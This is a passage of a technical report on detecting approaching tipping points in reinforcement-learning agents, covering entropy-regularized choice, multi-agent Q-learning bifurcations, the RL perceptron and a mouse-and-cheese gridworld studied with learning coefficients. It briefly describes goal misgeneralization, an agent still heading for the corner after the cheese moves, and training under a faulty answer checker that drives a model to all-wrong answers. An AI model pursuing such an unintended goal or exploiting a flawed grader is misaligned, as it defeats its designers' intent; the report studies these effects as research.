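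Xu's direct evidence comes from versions of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each. Slightly changing the safety reward model shifted scores on a range of safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts. These results fit the theory, but each condition had only one trained model, so ordinary variation between training runs might explain the differences. Two settings are also again too few to reveal a jump. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical validation.

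### Two actions and an entropy bonus

The following calculation is an illustration, not a model of any particular training run. An agent chooses between two actions, and action 1 is worth D more than action 2. The agent picks action 1 with probability p and maximizes

p·D + t·H(p)

where H is the entropy and t is its weight (t no longer stands for time). Networks usually represent such a choice by its logit, θ = log(p/(1 − p)). The slope of H with respect to p is −θ, so the slope of the whole objective is D − tθ. It is zero at θ = D/t, which gives

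p = 1/(1 + exp(−D/t))

As D rises from −2t to 2t, p rises smoothly from 12 to 88 percent. The width of the crossover is proportional to t, and as t approaches zero the curve becomes a step.

Now let the agent learn by following the gradient with respect to θ. With τ as training time,

dθ/dτ = p(1 − p)(D − tθ)

Near the optimum, a small disturbance decays at the rate

k = t·p(1 − p)

The table also gives the variance of p when random noise of constant size s disturbs the logit.

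| Value gap D | Probability of action 1 | Recovery rate k | Variance of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4t | 0.02 | 0.018 t | 0.009 s²/t |
| −2t | 0.12 | 0.105 t | 0.053 s²/t |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 t | 0.125 s²/t |
| 2t | 0.88 | 0.105 t | 0.053 s²/t |
| 4t | 0.98 | 0.018 t | 0.009 s²/t |

Recovery is fastest at the switch, about 14 times faster than at D = −4t, so there is no critical slowing down. The autocorrelation falls as the switch approaches, but the variance of p rises, which on its own would be a false alarm. The variance rises because the same fluctuation in the logit moves p more when p is near one half.

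The peak in the recovery rate depends on the learning rule. If the update were simply D − tθ, the recovery rate would be t everywhere, so recovery would still not slow down at the switch. Slowing requires feedback, as in the earlier model of two responses, where a response gains an advantage as it becomes more common.

Without the entropy bonus, the learning rule becomes

dθ/dτ = D·p(1 − p)

Learning now stalls near the tie because its speed is proportional to the gap D. An agent that starts with even odds needs a training time of about 13/D to choose the better action 90 percent of the time, so halving D doubles the time. New training runs would therefore take longer as the setting approaches the tie. This is a usable warning, but it reflects slow learning rather than slow recovery. At the tie itself, every value of p is equally good, so nothing pulls the agent back after a disturbance.

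Learning is also slow when the agent rarely tries the better action. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves a lower bound on the gradient that is proportional to the probability of the best action times the remaining shortfall in reward, so the guarantee weakens when either is small. In the two-action example, an agent that takes the better action once in 10,000 tries needs a training time of about 10,000/D to reach even odds. If the gap changes sign late in training, the old behavior can therefore last long after it has stopped being best. This resembles hysteresis, but more training would eventually remove it. The delay also depends on the algorithm. Under the idealized dynamics in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the logit changes at a constant rate, and if that rate is D, the same agent would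 need only about 9/D.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar contrast for language models whose answers are graded by an unreliable checker. Let J be the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Without a KL penalty, training eliminates wrong answers if J is positive and makes all answers wrong if J is negative. The paper calls this abrupt change in the outcome of learning a phase transition. With the penalty, the share of wrong answers settles between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with J. In the model without the penalty, as in the two-action example without entropy, the two extreme policies exchange stability at the threshold. The learning process can therefore have a bifurcation even where the best policy only switches.

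### What local sensitivity can predict

Another way to anticipate a change is to calculate how the current policy should adapt. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, start from a policy whose parameters θ give the highest return in their neighborhood when some condition has the value κ. The gradient of the return is zero there, and it must remain zero as κ changes and the optimum moves. This requirement gives the rate at which the best parameters change with κ:

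S = −H⁻¹M

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the return with respect to θ, and M measures how the gradient changes with κ. The adapted parameters are approximately θ + S·Δκ.

Shi and colleagues tested this in a game where two attackers try to get past a defender. Only one attacker carries a key, and κ sets how much the defender relies on its belief about which attacker has it. Before any retraining, the adapted policies earned 0.21 to 0.66 more return on average than the unadapted ones for six changes in κ, each between 0.2 and 0.6.

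In the two-action example with an entropy bonus, the method works even across the switch. S equals the rate at which D changes with κ, divided by t, so the predicted logit is exact if D changes linearly. Extrapolating p itself would fail, because a straight line from D = −4t predicts p = 0.09 at the tie, where the true value is 0.5. As t shrinks, S grows without limit. At t = 0 and D = 0, the return is flat in θ and H has no inverse. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the return curves downward in every direction from the optimum.

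The method fails differently when two separate strategies are each the best in their own neighborhood, like the safe road and the short road described earlier. H is then invertible for both, so the calculation follows the old strategy smoothly past the point where the other becomes better, without any sign of the switch. Near a fold, the curvature in one direction approaches zero, so H can reveal an approaching fold in the learning process. Detecting a switch between strategies requires comparing their returns.

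### The value gap as a warning

The most direct warning that the optimal policy is about to switch is a shrinking gap between the return of the current policy and that of the best alternative. When the control parameter is a reward weight, we can also use the gap to predict where the switch will occur because, as Ingebrand and colleagues note, the value of a fixed policy changes linearly with the reward.

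Suppose a robot's reward is the distance it covers minus w times the energy it uses. A fast gait covers 10 meters and uses 6 units of energy, while a slow gait covers 7 meters and uses 2. The fast gait's reward is higher by 3 − 4w, so the best gait switches from fast to slow at w = 0.75. Recordings of both gaits at w = 0 are enough to calculate this threshold. If the return of a single episode has a standard deviation of 2 near the threshold, 400 episodes of each gait would locate the threshold with a standard error of about 0.035. Retraining may improve each gait as w changes, which would shift the threshold somewhat.

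Changes in the environment are harder to extrapolate. Suppose the treadmill is 10 cells long, the agent moves one cell per step, γ is 0.99 and the smaller reward is available at once. Crossing takes 10/(1 − v) steps, where v is the treadmill's speed. After discounting, the larger reward is worth 8.0 more than the smaller one when the treadmill is still, 7.2 more at v = 0.5 and 2.7 more at v = 0.9. The difference reaches zero at v = 0.956, slightly before crossing becomes impossible at v = 1. A straight line through the first two values would put the switch above v = 4, so the experimenter has to keep measuring as v rises. Without discounting, the difference would stay at 9 until the agent could no longer cross, so measuring it would give no warning of the switch.

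Differences in value between individual actions are a poor substitute for differences in value between whole policies. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that in typical agents learning Atari games, the highest-valued action changed in about 10 percent of states after a single training update. Even in Pong, where the policy was arguably already optimal, it still changed in about 5 percent of states per update late in training. The highest-valued action switched more often when the gaps between action values were smaller, and an algorithm that widened the gaps reduced the switching. Most of these switches had little effect on performance, so an alarm based on the smallest action gap would constantly give false alarms. Running the competing policies from the same starting states and comparing their total returns is a better test.

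This comparison also requires knowing the rival policy. An agent that has never crossed the treadmill has no reliable estimate of the return from crossing. Experimenters can look for rivals by training extra agents with other random seeds or reward weights, then testing them under the current conditions. If training also favors simple policies, as in Elliott and colleagues' idealized learner, the gap between policies has to reflect differences in complexity as well as return.

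## Learning rules whose tipping points can be calculated

When agents learn together, the reward for one agent's action depends on what the others do. This often creates the kind of feedback that slows recovery before a switch in behavior. For a few learning rules, researchers can calculate the bifurcations exactly and check the warning signs against them.

### Smooth Q-learning

In the simplest form of Q-learning, an agent faces the same choice over and over. It keeps an estimate Q of each action's reward. After each try, it moves the estimate for the action it took a fraction α of the way toward the reward it received. It picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/d), where d is the exploration rate. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate when d is close to zero, and acts almost at random when d is large.

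Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study a smooth version in which many small updates merge into continuous change. Let x_i be the probability of action i, and r_i its average reward given how the other agents currently behave. With a suitable unit of time,

dx_i/dt = x_i · [(r_i − r̄) − d·(ln x_i − L)]

where r̄ and L are the averages of r and ln x over the agent's own actions. The first term moves probability toward actions with above-average reward, and the second moves it toward actions the agent rarely takes. The two balance when

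x_i = exp(r_i/d) / Σ_j exp(r_j/d)

for every action of every agent. This state is a quantal response equilibrium. As d approaches zero, it approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that if exploration itself counts as a benefit, an agent's total shortfall from the best fixed strategy never exceeds a constant in any game. They also prove that learning always converges to quantal response equilibria in "weighted potential games", where one function tracks how each agent's reward changes when it switches actions. But neither result determines which equilibrium the agents reach, and this can change abruptly with d.

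### A coordination game

Suppose two agents each choose between two actions, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. In this section, m is the probability of action 1 minus the probability of action 2. If both agents have the same m, the equilibrium condition becomes

m = tanh(m/(2d))

One solution is m = 0, where both agents choose at random. The right-hand side has slope 1/(2d) there, so m = 0 is the only solution when d is above 0.5. When d is below 0.5, there are two more solutions, one where both agents mostly choose action 1 and one where both mostly choose action 2. The same threshold follows from the general solution for games with two agents and two actions in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (Kianercy and Galstyan, 2011).

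Now disturb the random state slightly, so that the agents have small values m₁ and m₂. The learning rule gives

dm₁/dt = m₂/2 − d·m₁

and the same equation with the agents exchanged. If both lean toward the same action, the disturbance decays at the rate d − 0.5. If they lean in opposite directions, it decays at the rate d + 0.5.

| Exploration rate d | Probability of action 1 when stable | Recovery rate, same direction | Recovery rate, opposite directions |
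|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.24 or 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 or 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

This is textbook critical slowing down. As d falls from 1 to 0.55, recovery from a shared lean becomes ten times slower, and with constant noise the lean's variance rises tenfold. A straight line through the recovery rates at d = 1.0 and d = 0.7 reaches zero at exactly d = 0.5. The bifurcation is a continuous pitchfork, in which two new stable states branch off gradually from the old one, without a sudden jump. Raising d again restores the random state.

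The warning is easy to miss, however. The difference between the two agents' behavior recovers quickly throughout, so it doesn't show the slowing. Their average reward is (1 + m₁m₂)/2, so moving both agents' probability of action 1 from 0.50 to 0.55 raises it only from 0.500 to 0.505. Detecting the slowing from the reward alone would take very precise data.

The recovery rate for a shared lean is α(1 − 0.5/d) per Q-value update. With α = 0.1, a disturbance halves in about 14 updates at d = 1 and about 76 at d = 0.55. Kianercy and Galstyan prove that smooth Q-learning in two-action games cannot settle into lasting cycles at any positive exploration rate. They suspect that the cycles reported in an earlier analysis were slow convergence like this.

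### Folds and hysteresis

The picture changes if one action is slightly better. Pay each agent an extra h for choosing action 1, whatever the other does. The equilibrium condition is now

m = tanh((m + h)/(2d))

When h is 0.1 and both agents start out settled on action 2 at a low exploration rate, they choose action 1 more often as d rises: 8 percent of the time at d = 0.30, 14 percent at 0.34 and 20 percent at 0.36. At about d = 0.364, this state merges with an unstable state and both disappear in a fold bifurcation. The share of action 1 then jumps from 24 to 93 percent.

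Lowering d again does not restore the old behavior. The state that favors action 1 exists at every exploration rate, so the agents stay in it and end up almost always choosing action 1. Agents that start with high exploration and reduce it slowly follow the same state without passing through a fold. Returning the agents to action 2 would require changing the payoffs. At d = 0.4, for example, the state that favors action 2 vanishes when h rises above about 0.062, and the agents return to it only when h falls below about −0.062.

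The recovery rate falls before the fold, from 0.158 at d = 0.30 to 0.104 at d = 0.34, so it does give warning. As with the earlier fold, a straight line through these rates puts the fold too late, at d = 0.42, while a line through their squares puts it at 0.37. In the game without the bonus, the line through the unsquared rates was exact. Even a bonus of 0.01 replaces the pitchfork with a fold, at d = 0.47, so an experimenter could easily choose the wrong extrapolation. On a map of d against h, the folds for positive and negative h meet at d = 0.5 and h = 0, which is called a cusp bifurcation.

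### Unbounded gains and losses

Temporary exploration can therefore change the outcome permanently. Leonardos and Piliouras show this in the Stag Hunt, where two agents receive 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1.5 each if both hunt a hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter receives 2 and the stag hunter receives nothing. Hunting stags together gives both agents their highest reward, but the hare equilibrium is "risk-dominant" because hunting a hare is the better choice against a partner who chooses at random.

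If either agent explores enough for a while and both then stop exploring, they end up hunting hares, wherever they started. When both agents explore at the same rate, solving the equations gives a fold at a rate of about 0.36, where the share of stag hunting drops from 82 to 2 percent. Once exploration ends, each agent receives 1.5 instead of 3.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that such losses have no upper limit. For any number M, there is a game in which temporary exploration divides each agent's eventual reward by at least M, and another in which it multiplies the reward by at least M. For the loss, they use these payoffs:

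| | Other agent picks 1 | Other agent picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picks 1 | 2M | 0 |
| Agent picks 2 | 2M − 1 | 2 |

Action 1 earns 1 more than action 2 if the other agent picks 1, and 2 less if the other agent picks 2. The learning rule depends only on these differences, which M does not affect. Action 2 is risk-dominant, so temporary exploration can move the agents from a reward of 2M to a reward of 2. Raising the reward for picking action 1 when the other agent picks 2 from 0 to 1.5 makes action 1 risk-dominant, and exploration can then move the agents from a reward of 2 to a reward of 2M.

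With equal exploration rates, the fold in the first game lies at about 0.32 whether M is 2 or a million, and recovery slows in the same way before it. The second game has the same dynamics apart from a change of scale and swapped action labels. Slow recovery can therefore warn of a jump, but it cannot show how much reward is at stake or whether the jump would raise or lower it.

The outcome also depends on the agents' interests. In the Battle of the Sexes, both agents want to match but each prefers a different action. Leonardos and Piliouras found that the result in this game depended on when and how much each agent explored, and that the agents sometimes returned to where they started. They also simulated a game with ten actions per agent, starting near each of the 100 pairs of actions. After a period of strong exploration, all 100 runs reached the best outcome, worth 10. When one agent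 explored less, all 100 reached an outcome worth 9.56, including runs that started near the best outcome.

### A calculated threshold and real learners

Lovett and Fu (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes*, compared a calculated threshold with what learning agents do. In their game, N players choose positions along a line on which a resource is spread with standard deviation s. At each point, players share the resource according to how close they are, and a number σ sets how far each player's influence reaches. All players stay together at the resource's average position as long as

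σ > s·√((N − 2)/(N − 1))

Below this value, the players spread out. With three players, the formula gives a threshold of 0.189. Simulated players that followed the exact gradient of their reward separated at 0.188, but Q-learning agents separated only at about 0.169. With six players, these values were 0.239, 0.238 and 0.226. The Q-learning agents could not see the others' positions, chose actions partly at random and moved on a grid. Lovett and Fu think the coarse grid probably explains most of the delay, because it hides small rewards for moving off-center.

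Near this threshold, the players recover more slowly only from disturbances that push them apart. They remain stable against disturbances that move them all the same way, so their average position would give no warning. In the coordination game, by contrast, the agents' average behavior recovers more slowly near the threshold. Someone who did not know the game would have to monitor both the average and the differences between players.

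### Slow learning at a basin boundary

Learning can also be slow when no bifurcation is near. Barfuss (2024), in *Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, simulated two agents that can each cooperate or defect in a shared environment, which can be prosperous or degraded. In one experiment, Barfuss held the discount factor at 0.75, started one agent with a 0.95 probability of cooperating, and varied the other's initial probability of cooperating in the prosperous environment. Both agents ended up always defecting when that probability was below about 0.1648, and always cooperating when it was above.

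At this boundary, learning took about ten times as long as when the second agent started close to full cooperation, and about four times as long as when it started close to full defection. Barfuss calls this critical slowing down, but neither final state was losing stability, because the game and the learning rule stayed the same and only the starting point varied.

The coordination game shows why the delay occurs. At d = 0.4, the boundary between the two stable states passes through m = 0, which is unstable. A small shared lean grows at the rate 0.1, so starting ten times closer to the boundary adds about 23 units of time before the agents settle. Once settled, they recover from a small push at the rate 0.15, wherever they started. A long learning time thus shows that the agents started near a boundary, not that a bifurcation is approaching.

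Barfuss also varied the discount factor, with 250 random starting strategies at each value. The final behavior switched abruptly from defection to cooperation, and learning took longest around the switch. This is better evidence of critical slowing down, but the slow learning has other possible explanations. Some random starts lie near a boundary, and agents without an exploration term also learn slowly when their actions have nearly equal value. Slightly perturbing settled agents that keep exploring would help separate these effects.

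In the third experiment, which gave the clearest result, the same agents kept learning while the discount factor rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and then fell again. They switched to cooperation at about 0.83 as the factor rose and back to defection at about 0.71 as it fell. Barfuss used agents that never stop exploring, because agents that settle completely on one action can no longer respond when conditions change. Each step in the discount factor lasted up to 2,500 updates. A slower sweep would show whether delayed learning accounts for some of the gap between the two switching points.

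### The RL perceptron

In *The RL Perceptron* (2023), Patel, Lee and colleagues analyze a single agent whose policy has many weights. In each episode, the agent makes T choices between two actions, and a fixed "teacher" network defines which choices are correct. The agent receives a reward if every choice is correct and a penalty otherwise. In the limit of very many weights, two numbers describe learning exactly: the length of the agent's weight vector and its alignment with the teacher's. If the length is held fixed, only the normalized alignment ρ remains. The chance of a correct choice is

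P = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π

and the equations of Patel and colleagues reduce to

dρ/dτ = (r + p)(1 − ρ²)·P^(T−1)/√(2π) − (ρ/2T)·[r²·P^T + p²·(1 − P^T)]

where τ is training time, and r and p are the reward and the penalty, each multiplied by the learning rate. The first term is useful learning. The second is the noise that updates add to the weights. An untrained agent fails nearly every episode, so with a large penalty it receives a great deal of noise and little guidance.

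For T = 13 and r = 1, this equation has one stable state when the penalty p is below about 0.25, with roughly 91 percent of choices correct. At 0.25, a fold creates a second stable state with only about 55 percent correct. A new agent gets stuck there because this state lies between its starting point and the good one. But an agent that has already learned the task can keep its good policy until p reaches about 0.74, where a second fold removes it. Between these two penalties, the outcome therefore depends on the agent's history.

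Patel and colleagues measured how long new agents took to reach 99 percent of their final alignment. Small penalties made learning slightly faster, but larger ones slowed it. Near the critical penalty, the learning time followed a power law in the distance from that value. This is consistent with a fold, because just before the two new states appear, learning is already slow in the region where they will form. In the equation dx/dt = m − x² from the start of the report, where m is the control parameter, x takes about π/√|m| to pass through this region when m is slightly negative. The delay therefore doubles when the distance to the fold shrinks to a quarter.

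The increase in training time is a usable advance warning because it appears while new agents still reach good final performance. But small pushes to a trained agent would not reveal the fold at 0.25, because the agent's good policy remains stable there. Training times are also comparable only at the same T, because longer episodes slow early learning even without a penalty.

### Policies with limited information

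Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, study agents that have no memory and pay for the information they use. The agent minimizes

information/β + cost of the task

where information measures how much its actions depend on what it observes. A larger β makes information cheaper. One example has two positions and a reward for moving to the other position at each step. The agent cannot see where it is. If it always chooses at random, it earns half the possible reward. If it alternates, it earns all of it, but it has to pay attention to a clock.

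Let the agent favor "right" by an amount m on even steps and "left" by the same amount on odd steps. With a reward of 1, minimizing the total cost gives

m = tanh(βm)

This is the equation of the coordination game, with β in place of 1/(2d). In effect, the agent coordinates its own choices at successive steps. At β = 1, its best policy undergoes a period-doubling bifurcation, changing from constant randomness to a two-step cycle that becomes more regular as β rises.

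Fox and Tishby's other example is a robot that carries items along a corridor, using unreliable sensors for its location and load. As β rises, its policy develops a two-step cycle and then a four-step one. When the penalty on information is very small, the clock overrides both sensors, and the robot performs its unloading action on schedule even if the sensors show that it is empty or in the wrong place.

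They report that their optimization algorithm converges slowly near the bifurcations, but they do not measure how the slowing grows. This slowing occurs during the search for a policy, not in the behavior of a robot with a finished one. The instability of the constant policy depends on the algorithm. Above β = 1, their algorithm moves away from the constant policy after any small disturbance, whereas policy-gradient methods can generally find constant policies.

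As with the overcorrecting controller described earlier, an alarm based on rising autocorrelation can miss period doubling, because the autocorrelation at lag 1 falls toward −1 even though the variance still rises.

### From solvable models to deep networks

These models are solvable because a few numbers describe the whole learning process and because averages replace random experience. Two probabilities describe learning in the coordination game, and one or two numbers describe it in the RL perceptron. In the influencer's game, symmetry between the players reduces the stability calculation to a problem whose size does not grow with N.

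Deep networks usually lack these simplifications. Nobody knows in advance which combination of their millions of weights will recover slowly, and the coordination and influencer's games show that a reasonable guess can miss the slowing completely. In smooth Q-learning, every action's estimate improves at the same speed, but a real agent learns from random experience, which teaches it little about actions it seldom takes. The RL perceptron also leaves out a basic feature of reinforcement learning, that an agent's actions affect what it observes next.

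Adding agents can also make behavior more complicated. In *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024), Q-learning reaches a single fixed point above a critical exploration rate, but behaves in varied ways below it. In *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025), Leonte, Hussain and colleagues note that many learning algorithms cycle or become chaotic, and that adding agents may make this more likely. They prove that Q-learning still converges in large networks under conditions that depend on exploration, payoffs and how likely agents are to interact. Leonardos and Piliouras left out plots of games other than potential games because the simulation results depended too heavily on how they divided time into steps.

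Patel and colleagues tested part of their theory on neural networks by training agents on Pong and on modified versions of the video game Bossfight. The agents showed the predicted trade-off, in which a stricter condition for reward slows learning but improves the final policy. The experiments did not test whether learning slows near a critical penalty. One could test this by training new networks, each with a larger penalty than the last, and checking whether training time rises before final performance collapses.

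## A gridworld agent that learns in stages

Researchers can rarely calculate exactly how a deep network learns, but they can measure its performance exactly if the task is small enough. Elliott and colleagues, whose formula for the switch from a simple policy to a complex one appeared earlier, tested their theory on a network that steers a mouse toward cheese in a grid. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) then examined the inside of the same kind of network in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*. Their measurements help show whether anything in a deep network changes before its behavior does.

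### The mouse and the cheese

The grid has 11 by 11 open cells with walls around the edge. The mouse starts in one cell and the cheese lies in another, which gives 14,520 possible starting positions. At each step the agent moves the mouse up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall has no effect. The agent receives a reward of γ^(T−1) if the mouse reaches the cheese in T moves, where γ is the discount factor, and no reward if time runs out.

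The network receives the grid as an image. Three blocks of convolutional layers, which detect spatial patterns, feed into two fully connected layers and a final layer that scores the four moves. The network has 197,444 weights. The training algorithm is REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it.

The mixing parameter α sets how often the cheese lies outside the top-left corner. With probability 1 − α the cheese is in that corner, and with probability α it is in a random cell. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, most agents learn three policies in turn:

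- The blind policy moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
- The corner policy takes a shortest path to the top-left corner and passes through the cheese if it lies on the way.
- The cheese policy goes straight to the cheese.

Each of these policies lasts for a long stretch of training, and the changes between them are fast.

At α = 0 the agent sees cheese only in the corner. It learns to go to the corner, and keeps going there when the experimenters move the cheese. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. At α = 1 the corner has no special value, and the agent learns the cheese policy without first learning the other two. For values in between, the path also depends on γ. With γ = 0.99, all agents skipped the corner policy at α = 0.6 and 0.7. At α = 0.5, in the follow-up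 study, 25 of 104 skipped it, so agents trained under the same conditions can take different paths near this boundary.

### Regret and the local learning coefficient

The cheese policy earns the best attainable return, so its regret is zero. When the cheese is in a random cell, the corner policy reaches it from only 29 percent of starts, those where the cheese is neither below the mouse nor to its right. At γ = 0.98, the corner policy's regret is therefore about 0.62α, which is 0.37 at α = 0.6 and zero at α = 0.

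The theory also needs a measure of complexity. It takes one from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings produce the same behavior. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how precisely the weights must be set to keep regret low. Consider all the weight settings near a solution whose regret exceeds the solution's by less than some tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as

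tolerance^λ

Halving the tolerance leaves about a thousandth of the volume when λ = 10 and about a trillionth when λ = 40. A direction in which regret rises with the square of the distance adds one half to λ, and a direction that has no effect on regret adds nothing. This is why *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as an effective dimension.

Elliott and colleagues' idealized learner is Bayesian. It spreads probability over all weight settings and favors those with low regret on the n episodes seen so far. The share of probability around a solution depends on its free energy:

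F = n·G + λ·log n

where G is the solution's regret and log is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lower free energy gets more probability. The first term is the total regret over n episodes. The second comes from the volume rule, since n episodes can distinguish regrets only to within about 1/n. The volume of settings that look equally good is then proportional to n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is λ·log n.

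Suppose a simple policy has a regret of 0.30 and a coefficient of 10, while a complex policy has a regret of 0.10 and a coefficient of 40.

| Episodes n | Free energy, simple policy | Free energy, complex policy | Favored policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 212 | 299 | Simple |
| 1,000 | 369 | 376 | Simple, by about 1,400 to 1 |
| 1,042 | 382 | 382 | Neither |
| 1,080 | 394 | 387 | Complex, by about 640 to 1 |
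| 2,000 | 676 | 504 | Complex |

The complex policy becomes the more probable of the two near 1,040 episodes. The odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, so its share of the probability rises from 1 to 99 percent within about 54 episodes. The formula leaves out smaller terms. Elliott and colleagues also note that a different prior (the learner's initial distribution over weights) could delay or prevent the switch.

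### Why the switch gives no warning

This is an optimum switch, so recovery doesn't necessarily slow down before it. Adding episodes changes which solution the ideal learner selects, but not the shape of the regret around either solution.

The variance of regret across the ideal learner's distribution rises too late to be useful. At the switch, half the probability is at a regret of 0.30 and half at 0.10, which contributes 0.01 to the variance. At 1,000 episodes, this contribution is only about 0.00003.

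In the discussion under *Announcing Timaeus*, a post introducing the research group behind the gridworld studies, one participant compares Bayesian switches to first-order phase transitions in physics, such as freezing. Water can stay liquid well below its freezing point if nothing triggers the change. The participant says jumps during training belong to dynamical systems or catastrophe theory, and agrees that the link between these jumps and Bayesian switches is not obvious, though singular learning theory may provide one.

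The gridworld results suggest that the gap between the two can be very large. Elliott and colleagues measured average coefficients of about 126 for the corner policy and 329 for the cheese policy. With the corner policy's regret of 0.37, the formula predicts a switch at about 4,600 episodes. In the training run they show, the agent was still following the corner policy after 2,000 updates of at least 9,600 episodes each, or more than 19 million episodes in total. The comparison is rough because the measured coefficients depend on sampling settings and the ideal learner uses each episode far more efficiently. The theory did correctly predict the order of the policies, and Elliott and colleagues claim only this kind of qualitative agreement.

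The formula also helps explain why agents can get stuck at small α. If the coefficients stayed the same, lowering α from 0.6 to 0.01 would delay the ideal switch from about 4,600 episodes to about 420,000, and at α = 0 the switch would never happen. For any fixed amount of training, there would be a value of α below which the agent keeps heading for the corner. Elliott and colleagues mainly tested α from 0.4 to 0.7, so they did not locate this value for real agents.

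### When the blind policy ends

The time at which real agents leave the blind policy follows a simpler rule. Elliott and colleagues fitted the number of updates before agents switch from the blind policy to the corner policy as

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ)

The largest error was 9.1 percent. The dependence on γ makes sense if agents leave later when they have less to gain. Suppose the mouse starts five cells below the cheese, with both in the left column. Going straight up takes five moves, while the blind policy takes ten on average because half its moves push the mouse into the left wall.

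| γ | Extra return from going straight up | Updates before the switch at α = 0.5, from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.122 | 667 |
| 0.98 | 0.087 | 919 |
| 0.99 | 0.047 | 1,674 |

The product of the last two columns is always close to 80, so the time to switch is almost inversely proportional to the gain. As with two nearly tied actions, a long delay before switching can result from a weak incentive to change rather than slow recovery.

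Researchers can use the fit to estimate when a new run will switch, without measuring the agent. But the fit requires completed runs at similar settings, and it cannot show whether a particular agent will switch earlier than estimated.

### Measuring the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a network of this size, so Elliott and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They started from a saved checkpoint and changed the weights in 6,000 small steps. Each step combined a move toward lower regret, a pull back toward the checkpoint and some random noise. The estimate is

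λ ≈ nβ · (average regret along the way − regret at the checkpoint)

Here nβ controls how strongly regret constrains the weights relative to the noise. They set it to 1,000 and averaged over five such chains per checkpoint.

The sampler's settings must be chosen carefully. If the noise is too weak, the sampler may continue training and find better policies. If it is too strong, the weights drift until the agent is no better than a generic one. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too strong, the regret hardly changes and random error dominates the estimate. With nβ = 1,000, a coefficient of 329 means the noise raised regret by 0.329 on average, more than a third of the best attainable return. The estimate therefore describes how the agent responds to fairly large disturbances, and may differ from the theoretical coefficient, which concerns very small ones.

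In 25 runs at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the average coefficient was 28 for the blind policy, 126 for the corner policy and 329 for the cheese policy. It jumped upward at each switch while regret dropped. The three pairs of average coefficient and average regret do not lie on a straight line, so the coefficient is not just regret in another form. The coefficient also fell gradually late in training, when the cheese policy and its regret were nearly constant. The overall size of the weights rose steadily throughout training, without jumps.

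A rising coefficient is different from critical slowing down. If one direction flattened completely before a bifurcation, the coefficient would fall by 0.5, which is too small to notice when the standard deviation for the corner policy was 47. Detecting a single slow direction requires looking at directions separately, or disturbing the agent and timing its recovery.

### Susceptibilities

The follow-up study divides the network into six parts: the three convolutional blocks, the two fully connected layers and the final layer. A susceptibility measures how one part's effective complexity changes when a particular start becomes slightly more common in training.

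It is not necessary to retrain the network for each start. Elliott and colleagues sample weight settings around a checkpoint, letting only the part of interest, C, vary. For each sample they calculate the regret over the usual mix of starts, G, and the regret from start s alone, G(s). The susceptibility is

χ = −covariance of [G − G at the checkpoint] and [G(s) − G]

χ is negative if changes to a part that raise overall regret raise it even more from start s. Making this start more common would then hold the part more tightly in place and lower its effective complexity. If these changes do less harm from start s than on average, χ is positive. This is another case of a rule from physics that links how a system responds to a small push with how it fluctuates at random, though the fluctuations here come from the sampler, not from training.

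During the blind stage, the agent behaves the same way at every start, but susceptibilities are already larger when the mouse begins below the cheese, to its right, or both. Elliott and colleagues see this as a sign of latent geometric "understanding". A simpler possible explanation is that the blind policy can reach the cheese from these starts, so small changes to the weights affect the return there. At most other starts, the agent earns nothing with or without such changes.

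Two small groups of starts do not fit this pattern. In one, the mouse begins in the top row and the cheese lies just below the corner. In the other, the mouse begins in the left column and the cheese lies just to the right of the corner. The blind policy takes the mouse into the corner, next to the cheese, where a single stray move would earn the reward. This probably explains why susceptibilities at these starts were about four times as large as at other starts that the blind policy cannot solve.

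When agents first learn the cheese policy, they reach the cheese equally well from every side, but the susceptibilities separate the starts into two clusters, one with the starts that the corner policy already handled and one with the rest. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simpler procedure for the old cases and adds a more complex one for the new cases. The clusters gradually merge while the policy stays nearly the same. In 30 runs at α = 0.6, the median agent's learning coefficient fell to 36 percent of its initial value over this period.

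At α = 1 there is no corner policy to inherit, yet 79 percent of 101 agents treated one or two directions differently from the others. The initial weights largely determined which directions. When Elliott and colleagues repeated training from the same initial weights with different random experience, the agents treated the same direction differently again.

### Checks by altered training and steering

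To test whether the unusual starts near the corner matter, Elliott and colleagues removed them from training.

| Training starts | Runs with the cheese policy by update 5,000 | By the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| All starts | 35% | 91% |
| Without the starts near the top-left corner | 18% | 67% |
| Without mirror-image starts near the bottom-right corner | 37% | 89% |

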